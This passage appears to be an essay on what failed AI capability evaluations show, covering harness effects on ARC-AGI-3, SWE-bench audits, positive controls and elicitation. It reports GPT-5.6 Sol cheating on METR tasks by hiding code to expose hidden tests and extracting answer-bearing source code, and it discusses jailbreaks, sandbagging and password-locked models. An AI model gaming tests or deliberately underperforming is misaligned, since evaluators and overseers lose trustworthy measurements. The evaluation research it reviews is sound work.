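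They propose that a model has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks and assume that language models are not agents, so trying can't require a wish or an intention. The word still has to distinguish work on the task from work on something else that happens to produce the same output. In practice, testers can take a model to be trying to add when the prompt and the other conditions have set it to work on the sum, so that its answer depends on the numbers. They can check this by changing 34 to 35 and seeing whether the answer becomes 58.

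"S tried" is another auxiliary assumption in the sense of Duhem's problem, and it is usually easy to check. If the log shows that S spent eight hours editing the faulty program, running the tests and revising its work, then S was trying.

Refusals are harder to interpret. Suppose the 20 tasks ask for working malware and S declines every one. That counts against the rate claim about S as ordinary customers receive it, since S completed nothing. It doesn't affect the existence claim, because *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) can make models answer requests they normally refuse. Whether S gives criminals any uplift depends on whether they can find such a prompt, or can get useful pieces of the work by asking innocent-looking questions. The conditional claim, about what S would do if it tried, remains untested because S never tried.

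This looks like a licence to excuse anything. If "it wasn't really trying" is always available, no failure could ever refute a conditional claim. The way out is to decide what counts as trying before the runs, by some sign other than success. Researchers could give S harmless tasks that need the same skills, or test a version of S without the refusal training. If that version works on the malware for eight hours and gets nowhere, its failures count. (A model that deliberately does poor work is a more difficult case, since its output resembles an honest attempt.)

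Researchers also have to say which methods they may use to get the model to perform the task. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs. They applied a pattern of activity from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to a related 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without any change to its parameters. The claim that the smaller model can't reach 15% accuracy on this benchmark is therefore true if it excludes steering and false if it allows it.

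### What a complete target specifies

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the target of an evaluation an explicit element of its scheme, and Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document their modelling decisions. For a negative result to refute anything, the record needs at least eight entries. For S they might be:

| Entry | For S |
| --- | --- |
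| System version | The March release, with its usual refusal training |
| Surrounding software | The developer's own agent program, default settings |
| Tools | A code editor, a terminal and the test runner, with no web access |
| Budget | Eight hours and $200 per task, one attempt |
| Task family | F, with a list from which researchers draw at random |
| Success criterion | The repaired program passes hidden tests that S has not read or altered |
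| Rate | At least 30% of tasks |
| Date | Runs completed in April |

The date matters because a developer may update a model without changing its name, and a system with web access may find an answer in June that nobody had published in April.

The first two entries overlap. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its surrounding software as a convention. If researchers keep some piece of software fixed in every evaluation, they may as well count it as part of the model. Whoever makes a claim should say which software they count as part of the model. A claim about the bare parameters is much harder to refute than one about a finished product, because its defender can always propose different software.

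### One model, two harnesses

A model's score can depend heavily on its *harness*, the software that passes the model its inputs and carries out its outputs. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares how many actions a player needs with how many people needed, so it isn't simply the percentage of games won. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

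The first, the Standard harness, is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings as well, but that explains very little of the gap:

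| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At every setting, the Standard harness results count against the claim that Astra can score at least 90%, and the Provider Adapter results support it. Both sets of results are valid. A broken grader would invalidate a run, but the Standard harness worked as its designers intended, so 62.7% is an accurate measure of Astra's performance in that harness. It would be a mistake to report, without mentioning the harness, that Astra can't learn these games as efficiently as people do.

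OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how such a failure can arise. OpenAI investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also support it.

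Which harness to use depends on the claim. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Mixing the two misleads people in the other direction, by exaggerating the gap between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also printed, used the Provider Adapter for Astra and the Standard harness for Sol. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

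### One set of runs, three success criteria

Researchers can reach opposite verdicts with the same model, harness and tasks by changing what counts as success, as METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon show.

Suppose someone claims that Sol can complete 50-hour tasks half of the time. The result depends on how cheating attempts are scored. If they count as failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the claim fails. If they are discarded, the interval is too wide to decide the claim. If they count as successes, the estimate is far above 50 hours and the claim looks true. These estimates are too uncertain to settle whether Sol can do this.

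METR uses "cheating" to mean that the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

For a customer who wants working software, such a run is a failure, and counting it as one suits a rate claim about honest work. For the conditional claim, there is a reason to discard the run instead. Like the model that answers 57, a model that steals the answer has succeeded at something other than the task, so the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task by trying. But discarding these runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. It might be better to run those tasks again with different instructions, because METR believes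 that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

### Can AI agents do open-ended research?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result on a much broader capability. An *agent* here is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. The researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

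They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was about building an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data, without needing the correct answers for that data.

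Both agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for graphics processors, its own computer and access to the open web. People intervened three times, to patch a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline and to ask for a more readable draft.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, and both reviewers were confident in their scores. The alarm agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The robot workers made the same mistake when they declared a drawer impossible to open. David Africa found the persona paper's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".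 Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

According to the logs, the persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. AI reviewers working for the agents repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

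Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, in case OpenClaw had caused the earlier failures. This agent had the opposite trouble with money and exhausted its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset, whereas the Opus agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. Otherwise the researchers saw many of the same failures, including experiments too small to support their conclusions and no new contribution. That judgement is their own, as they report no scores from the original authors for this run.

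The two rejections are strong evidence against a claim that Opus 4.8, in this set-up, would satisfy the authors nine times out of ten, because at that rate two rejections would have a probability of 1%. At a claimed rate of 50%, the probability is 25%. Before the experiments, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept", and their median answer was 30%. If that was the true rate, two rejections were about as likely as not (0.7² is 0.49).

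This arithmetic leaves out the scores and logs, which show that neither paper came close to acceptance and that both agents failed in much the same way. One would expect this from a persistent weakness, not bad luck. It's hard to say how much weight this deserves, because the researchers chose the two questions rather than drawing them at random from a larger family. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The Sol run used a different model in a different harness, so it had a different target and doesn't turn "0 of 2" into "0 of 3". It does make OpenClaw a less likely cause of the failures.

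The existence claim, that some AI system has produced or could produce publishable research, has not been refuted, and some evidence supports it. Kirgis and colleagues mention a system called Zochi, whose developer reported that a major language conference had accepted its paper in 2025, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. They give such acceptances little weight because peer review is erratic and developers need not disclose rejected submissions, but a single genuine case would be enough to establish the existence claim.

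The conditional claim, that the model could find a good answer if someone kept it working, is harder to refute. An agent that stops with most of its money unspent may not have done as much as it could. That doesn't matter for the claim that an agent can carry out a research project *by itself*, because managing time and money is part of the job, but it does matter for the narrower conditional claim. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and the reasoning rather than the quantity of work. The Sol agent gives their view some support, because it spent all its money and still produced a poor paper.

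The study doesn't test whether agents speed up human researchers, since no human researcher worked with one. Its results are mildly encouraging on that point, though. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, needing help only with the bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about their expectations had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. These runs are evidence against the claim that agents can't do the engineering side of AI research. The researchers also concede that AI could accelerate AI research without ever taking over open-ended projects of this kind.

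Kirgis and colleagues write that their results are early evidence that "today's frontier models" can't answer open-ended research questions that take weeks. "Early evidence" is fair, but "today's frontier models" covers more systems than they tested. They couldn't include Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and their paper is dated 10 August 2026, some weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A claim that Astra can do this research is about a different system at a later date, so testing it would need separate runs.

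## The counterfactual: what would have happened if the claim were true

The rejection of Claude Opus 4.8's two papers counts against the model only if the same reviewers would have accepted good papers. If they rejected nearly everything, they would have rejected a capable agent's papers too. So once researchers have specified the claim they are testing, they have to ask what the study would have shown if that claim were true.

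People use "counterfactual" for two questions about a study. The *test counterfactual* is whether the test would have shown the capability if the system had it. The *component counterfactual* is what would have happened without a particular part of the system, or without a particular aid, if everything else had stayed the same. Which one researchers need depends on the claim.

| Claim | What researchers need to know | Usual method |
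| --- | --- | --- |
| S completes at least 30% of the tasks in F | Whether the test would have recorded S's successes | Positive control |
| S's planning module makes it better at F | How S would have done with the module off | Replay |
| Engineers repair more programs with S | How the engineers would have done without S | Comparison group |

For claims about a contribution, we also need to ask what the test would have shown if the claim were true. When a comparison finds no difference, the measurement may have been too crude to detect one.

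### How much one failure is worth

Take a single trial, such as one run of S on one task. Let q₁ be the chance that the trial shows a success if the claim is true, and q₀ the chance that it shows one if the claim is false. A true claim gives n independent failures a probability of (1 − q₁)ⁿ, and a false claim gives them a probability of (1 − q₀)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of n failures is therefore

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

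Your odds on the claim after seeing the result should equal your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules the claim out. Researchers often measure the evidence in bits, where each bit against a claim halves its odds.

The formula in this form comes from Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec. Kaur writes about attempts to provoke harmful output, so there q₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. The algebra is the same for capabilities. It is also elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so anyone can check the sums:

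| q₁ | q₀ | Ratio for one failure | Evidence against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1/0.9, or 0.11 | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1/0.15, or 0.67 | 0.58 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | None |

These rates are invented for illustration. A capable system passes each of the three tests nine times out of ten. If someone starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely to be true, one failure on the test in the top row should lower that to 10%. A failure on the test in the bottom row should change nobody's mind, because an incapable system passes it just as often as a capable one.

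For S, the claim sets q₁ at 0.3 or more. If the rival hypothesis is a success rate of 1%, each failure gives half a bit of evidence against the claim. The 20 failures together give about 10 bits, which is the factor of a thousand calculated earlier. An existence claim with no limit on attempts gives no usable q₁, so failures barely count against it.

Researchers have to be careful about what they count as one trial. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply. That is one trial, and counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Similarly, if S makes 50 attempts at a single repair within its eight hours, they count as one trial.

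Errors in q₁ and q₀ mainly weaken the evidence from different results. In the top row's test, a success and a failure each carry 3.17 bits. If lucky guesses raise q₀ from 0.1 to 0.5, a success carries only 0.85 bits, but a failure still carries 2.32. If a faulty grader instead lowers q₁ from 0.9 to 0.5, a success carries 2.32 bits and a failure only 0.85.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) worry that generative AI produces convincing scientific results whether or not there is anything to find. They want researchers to run the whole analysis on a *negative control*, a case where the thing they are looking for is absent. This measures q₀. Anyone who wants to rely on a failure rather than a success mostly needs to measure q₁.

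### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a case where researchers already know the capability is present, so they can check that the test detects it. Drug trials have long used the idea. Ng explains in *Three Treatment Groups* that if patients on a new drug do no better than patients on a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't have told a working drug from a placebo. To find out which, researchers can add a third group that takes an established drug. If that group improves and the new drug's group doesn't, the trial was sensitive enough and the new drug probably doesn't work.

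As a control on S's grader, researchers could submit correct solutions to tasks from F as if S had written them. Suppose the grader accepts only 40%. A system that solves 30% of the tasks would then show a success on only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of them, and the chance of 20 recorded failures would rise from 0.0008 to 0.88²⁰, or about 0.08. The result would still favour the 1% rival over the 30% claim, but by a factor of about 12 instead of a thousand. The researchers would need about 56 failures to restore the factor of a thousand, so they would do better to fix the grader.

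The figure of 0.08 assumes that the grader's mistakes fall independently on each task. They might not:

| How the grader misses 60% of real successes | Chance of 20 recorded failures if S solves 30% of tasks |
| --- | --- |
| It misses each success independently | 0.08 |
| It rejects everything on 60% of days, and all 20 runs share a day | 0.60 |

In the second case, S's failures provide almost no evidence, since an incapable system would produce the same record 93% of the time. Researchers can guard against this by mixing the control solutions in with S's answers on the same day. They should also keep S's files so that a repaired grader can score them again, because a list of 20 entries that all read "fail" doesn't show which answers were correct.

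Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a capability, but almost none report how often their tests detect it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is an exception, although its reference was human work rather than a model. METR asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project) to review 296 code changes written by AI models and 47 written by humans, without telling them which changes were human. The same projects had accepted all 47 human changes years before, but the maintainers approved only about 68% of them.

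A change good enough for the real project had about a one in three chance of being rejected in the study. METR corrects for this by dividing every model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't produce acceptable work, because the models had no chance to revise their changes after feedback, as a human contributor would.

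The correction is approximate. The approval rate is based on 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes as often as good human ones.

Where no natural example exists, researchers can plant one. In *Where Cognition Lives*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) built small AI systems that work through a problem in steps, and tested whether the earlier steps held information about whether the system would succeed that the last step lacked. They trained a small program called a probe to look for this information. At first the probe overfitted, learning quirks of its training data and doing worse on new data, which would have hidden a real signal. The researchers noticed because they had planted an artificial signal.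 With a probe that could detect planted signals, they measured a gain of 0.0007, far below the 0.03 they had decided would matter.

Their rule is to report a null result only if the instrument detects a planted effect *of the threshold size*, because a probe that finds a very large planted signal may still miss one of 0.03. Following this rule, they withheld another null claim because its control had failed.

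A control can also show whether anything can pass a very strict test. In *Auditing Discovery Claims*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited a program that designs RNA molecules to fold into knotted shapes. It succeeded on 43 of 60 targets according to the prediction software it had used while searching, but on only one when three predictors had to agree. Either the program had learned to exploit one predictor's errors, or the stricter standard rejected almost everything.

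Chen and colleagues therefore tried programs written by language models. Where these programs and the original had both satisfied the predictor used in the search, an outside predictor confirmed 29% of the new designs and under 10% of the original's. The outside predictor could evidently approve designs, so its low opinion of the original program was informative. (This doesn't show how often a good design would satisfy all three predictors together.)

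### The SWE-bench Verified audit

The errors that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified are a good example of a low q₁. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes the audit that found them. Each of the benchmark's 500 problems gives the model a description of a bug and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. Hidden tests then check the model's fix.

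OpenAI used the results of 64 runs of its o3 model to pick the 138 problems it audited. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) were flawed and extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable programmer.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One problem involved changing a tool called pylint, and its tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. The description of one problem in the mathematics library SymPy covered one bug, but its tests covered three, and models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

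These flaws are in the problems themselves, so they recur on every run. If a model fails the pylint problem 64 times because it keeps choosing a name other than the one the test requires, all 64 failures reflect the same flaw in the test.

The most obvious positive control, running the original human repair, would have missed this flaw. Every problem comes with such a repair, and all of them pass because the tests were written to go with them. The human repair in pylint does define `get_annotation`. To expose the flaw, researchers need at least one correct solution, and preferably several, from people who haven't seen the original.

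The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so if all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. When OpenAI published, the best score was 80.9%, after six months of slow progress. The slowdown was therefore poor evidence that models were reaching the limits of their skill.

Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that fails such a problem may well be a better programmer than one that passes it.

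Other estimates of the error rate are lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in the whole benchmark are flawed. METR had maintainers read some of the AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change, though this result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. METR checked whether the rejected solutions were correct, which is closer to what one needs for q₁ than OpenAI's search for tests that would reject a correct solution. But METR's sample was small and came from only three projects.

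Flawed tests also account for a larger share of failures as models improve. When a model fails 350 of the 500 problems, most of those problems are sound. But a model that scores 80.9% fails only about 96, and the 82 flawed problems could be most of them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human reviewers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and that an automated review with human supervision found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, which lowers q₁. Others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, which raises q₀.

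### Removing a component and running the system again

A firm that adds a planning module to an AI system usually wants to know whether the module was worth adding. The complete system's score isn't enough to determine this, because the system might have done equally well without the module.

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, use *replay*. Their systems plan stock orders, and the data are real sales records from three public retail datasets. In each period, the planner forecasts demand and places an order, and only then learns what customers bought. The researchers run the same history twice, with the same information, limits and costs, and change only the component they are testing. Their October 2026 paper requires four observations before a component gets credit for a result. If one of them is missing, the negative result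 has a different meaning each time:

| Stage | Question | What follows if the answer is no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | Was the component in the system? | The study tested a different system |
| Opportunity | Did the component have a chance to act? | The component remains untested |
| Plan change | Did the system then do anything different? | The component made no difference in these runs |
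| Consequence | Did the difference help? | The claimed benefit did not appear under these conditions |

One of the planners tested averaged several forecasts and used a control to stop orders from changing too quickly. Together, these two additions reduced average cost by about 11,435 units. Replay showed that averaging alone reduced it by about 11,436 and that the control raised it by 0.8. The control came into use in 16.9% of 681 comparisons and changed only 15 of the final plans. Anyone who looked only at the combined result might have wrongly credited the control with reducing cost.

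A component can also pass the third stage and fail the fourth. A planner that looked several periods ahead changed the orders. It reduced costs in several settings with long delivery times, but in one dataset it raised costs by 7.6% when capacity was tight. The claim that the planner doesn't help is therefore true only under some conditions.

Running a counterfactual can give a different result from reasoning about it. Xu, Lyu and colleagues tested a limit on how often a planner may switch between forecasting models. In 599 cases the planner already stayed within the limit, so imposing it should have changed nothing. But when they ran the planner with the limit, it took a different path in 19 of those cases. The planner searches only some of the possible paths, and the limit can change which ones it keeps along the way. Some of these differences may not have affected the orders or the cost,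 but finding that out required running the planner both with and without the limit.

Replay is harder with an AI agent like S because running it twice with identical settings can give different results. Researchers therefore need repeated runs with the component and without it. A comparison can also fail because both versions do badly. Suppose S completes none of its 20 tasks, whether its planning module is on or off. If the module doubles S's success rate from 1% to 2%, S would still fail every task in both conditions about 55% of the time. To learn whether the module helps, the researchers would need tasks that S sometimes completes.

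Replay is usually impossible with people, because an engineer who has already repaired a program can't approach it fresh. Researchers who study uplift therefore compare groups, ideally assigned at random. If the groups perform equally, the researchers still have to show that the study would have detected a useful difference. They could do this by giving a third group an aid already known to work, as Ng recommends for drugs.

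### When nobody has the capability yet

A positive control needs something that already has the capability. If S is supposed to be the first system that can do the tasks in F, no other system can serve as the control. The researchers can't show that their test detects the capability until some system passes it, and people who distrust the test will also doubt that a pass demonstrates the capability.

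Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes how the sociologist Harry Collins set out the same argument in physics. Collins argued that physicists consider an instrument good because it produces good results, and consider the results good because the instrument produced them. In his view, calibration can't break this circle by itself, so agreement from outside the experiment has to. Allan Franklin replied that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results. Physicists feed the instrument a substitute signal they understand and check whether it responds properly. One of Collins's cases was the early search for gravity waves, which Franklin considers atypical of physics experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*.

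Franklin's answer works quite well for a rate claim about an AI system, because the claim itself gives the rate at which S would actually succeed. Researchers therefore don't need a capable AI system to work out how likely a negative result would be. They only have to measure how often the tasks reach S intact and how often the grader accepts a correct answer. Suppose the claimed success rate is 0.3, the instructions and tools arrive intact in 95% of runs, and the grader accepts 90% of correct solutions. Then q₁ is at least 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.26, and the chance of 20 failures is about 0.003.

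Human experts can partly replace the missing reference. If a programmer solves the tasks from the same instructions, the tasks are possible and the instructions are clear. However, people don't use the harness, the software that connects a model to its task, so their success doesn't show that it works. For example, human players of the ARC-AGI-3 games could not have discovered that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move.

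Easier versions of the task do check that software. Researchers might tell S which line of each program is faulty and ask only for the repair. Xu, Lyu and colleagues similarly cut their planning problem down to 40 cases small enough for a computer to try every possible plan. Their approximate planner chose the same orders as the exhaustive search in all 40. They say this doesn't prove it would do so on the full problem, and their caution is sensible. The ARC harness, for example, dropped old moves only from long conversations, so an easy game might end too soon to show that.

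Researchers can plant a solution to check whether a full-length run would record a success. For example, they could put a finished repair in S's workspace near the end of an eight-hour run and tell S to submit it. If the run is still scored as a failure, something is wrong with the tools, the clock or the grader. But S didn't have to find the repair, so the test doesn't show whether the tools were adequate for finding it.

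Even with all three, researchers have to assume that the test would treat S's real successes the same way as the substitutes. Kaur acknowledges this assumption, which fails if, for instance, a model deliberately does worse when it recognises a test.

The counterfactual is most doubtful when a person or another AI model marks the work by judgement. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges give higher scores to systems whose mistakes resemble their own, so a judge that approves a planted human solution may still mark down an equally good one from S. The paper also argues that an evaluator cannot certify more than it can distinguish. If S wrote a correct proof that none of its judges could follow, they would probably record a failure, and a control made of ordinary proofs would not reveal the mistake. A program that checks each logical step would help if S could write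 its proof in a form the program accepts.

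## Elicitation: whether the test drew out what the model can do

Even with a sound grader, S must produce a correct answer to pass. Whether it does depends partly on *elicitation*, which means the prompting, tools, training and computing budget researchers use to draw out a system's best performance. With poor elicitation, a capable system can fail a well-built test.

### Competence and performance

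In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the capacity a person has, from *performance*, what the person does with it on a particular occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the same distinction. For testing, this means that a single success or failure doesn't establish whether a system has a capacity, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

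Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence in a way that suits machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that when a language model succeeds, AI researchers ask whether it really has the competence, but when it fails, they tend to assume it doesn't.

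Some failures come from a secondary demand of the task, which Millière and Rathkopf define as a demand that lowers performance and is separate from the capability under test. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. They used two methods: asking a model which sentence was better, and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Asking the model also requires it to answer questions *about* grammar, which is a different skill from following grammar.

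People can disagree about whether a task demand is separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, which language models do unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. But counting along an unfamiliar alphabet is arguably part of solving an analogy in it. The failures count against the claim that those models can solve such puzzles unaided, but they leave open what the models could do with the tool.

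Researchers can sometimes determine whether a particular demand of a task caused a failure by removing that demand. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models that handle images and video as well as text. They split each task into steps and gave the models the correct answers to the earlier steps. On tasks that mainly test reasoning, accuracy rose from 41% to 72%, so many of the original failures probably came from earlier mistakes, such as misreading the picture. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72% to 75% of the errors remained, and those are better evidence of a real gap in ability. The gain on reasoning tasks is harder to interpret, because *wrong* answers to the earlier steps also raised accuracy in 10 of the 12 models. Perhaps seeing how the problem divides into steps helped the models with the reasoning itself.

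### Whether a capability that nobody can draw out still counts

One objection to the phrase "ideal conditions" is that if S fails with every prompt, tool and budget anyone would realistically use, it's hard to see what we add by saying that S has the competence anyway. A firm that wants its software repaired has no use for a skill that appears only under conditions the firm will never create. Wang and colleagues would call the capability absent after enough failed attempts, and Balasubramanian and colleagues require a capability to persist despite small changes in wording.

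We tolerate slips when judging human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to count them only against models. One could instead excuse slips by both people and models, or count both under matched conditions.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. If the task is to translate French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

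They admit that it is then hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there might be a better prompt that nobody has found. So the objection is right about claims about ordinary use, but it fails for claims about what a determined person could get out of S. Someone who wants to misuse a model may spend weeks looking for the one prompt that works. Anyone making a capability claim should therefore state whose efforts it covers.

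### How much each kind of effort can change

Rewriting the instructions is easy but unreliable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts (standing instructions that come before the task) on a set of models. One model, Oak, gained 8 percentage points on a set of computer-security puzzles. But different models responded to different prompts, and some improved with prompts that had nothing to do with the task (the sixteen included Bible verses). A study that tries only one prompt can easily underestimate a model by several points.

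The software around a model can matter much more than the instructions it is given. Changing two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Better instructions would probably not have done this, because the harness was discarding the model's reasoning whatever the instructions were.

More attempts also help. If each independent attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. Wang and colleagues tested models from three families, and their measured results closely matched such calculations, averaged over problems.

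Extra attempts help much less if they repeat the same mistake, as when the robot-arm workers kept trying small variations on a failed approach. Extra attempts are also useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer.

A model that fails a problem may solve it when given more computation. In an updated version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2025 experiment by Geiping and colleagues, whose model can process its internal state repeatedly before it answers. In one test, the model had to fill in a missing word in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The effect can be large in commercial models too. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times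 as high with maximum reasoning as with low reasoning, although it also scored higher with no reasoning than with low.

Further training had the largest effect on Oak. Taylor and colleagues trained it repeatedly on a single transcript in which a stronger model, from Anthropic's Claude family, solved a security puzzle. Oak's score on those puzzles rose by 35 points, compared with 8 from prompting. They kept the version from whichever stage of training scored best on the test itself, which probably exaggerates the gain a little.

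### Whether training revealed the capability or created it

Before the test, another team had trained Oak to do badly on the security puzzles unless its input contained a password. With the password, its score rose by only 13 points. The other 22 points may have come from ability that even the password didn't release, or the training may have taught Oak something new.

The earlier failures were misleading about the untrained model if the training revealed a capability it already had, but not if the training created the capability. Taylor and colleagues saw one obvious case in which training created it. After training on one game of tic-tac-toe, most of their models scored nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration.

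The most direct control is to give the same training to a comparison model that starts with a similar score but lacks the capability. If both models improve equally, the training is teaching the capability rather than revealing it. Taylor and colleagues had something close to this control, a small Llama model that nobody had trained to hide anything. It gained 10 points on one group of reasoning questions, so a 10-point gain from such training is poor evidence of a hidden capability, and a 35-point gain is better evidence. The control is imperfect because the small model may also have had some unexpressed ability.

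Researchers can also limit what the training can teach. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human-labelled answers matched or exceeded training with them on various tasks. Since nobody supplied the correct answers, the gains probably came largely from what the models had already learned.

A stricter approach leaves the model's parameters unchanged, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did in their steering experiments. They steered a 14-billion-parameter model with a pattern taken from versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. The larger model's developer had also trained it further, and that version scored only 67.8%. The pattern was the same for every problem, so it can't have contained the answers.

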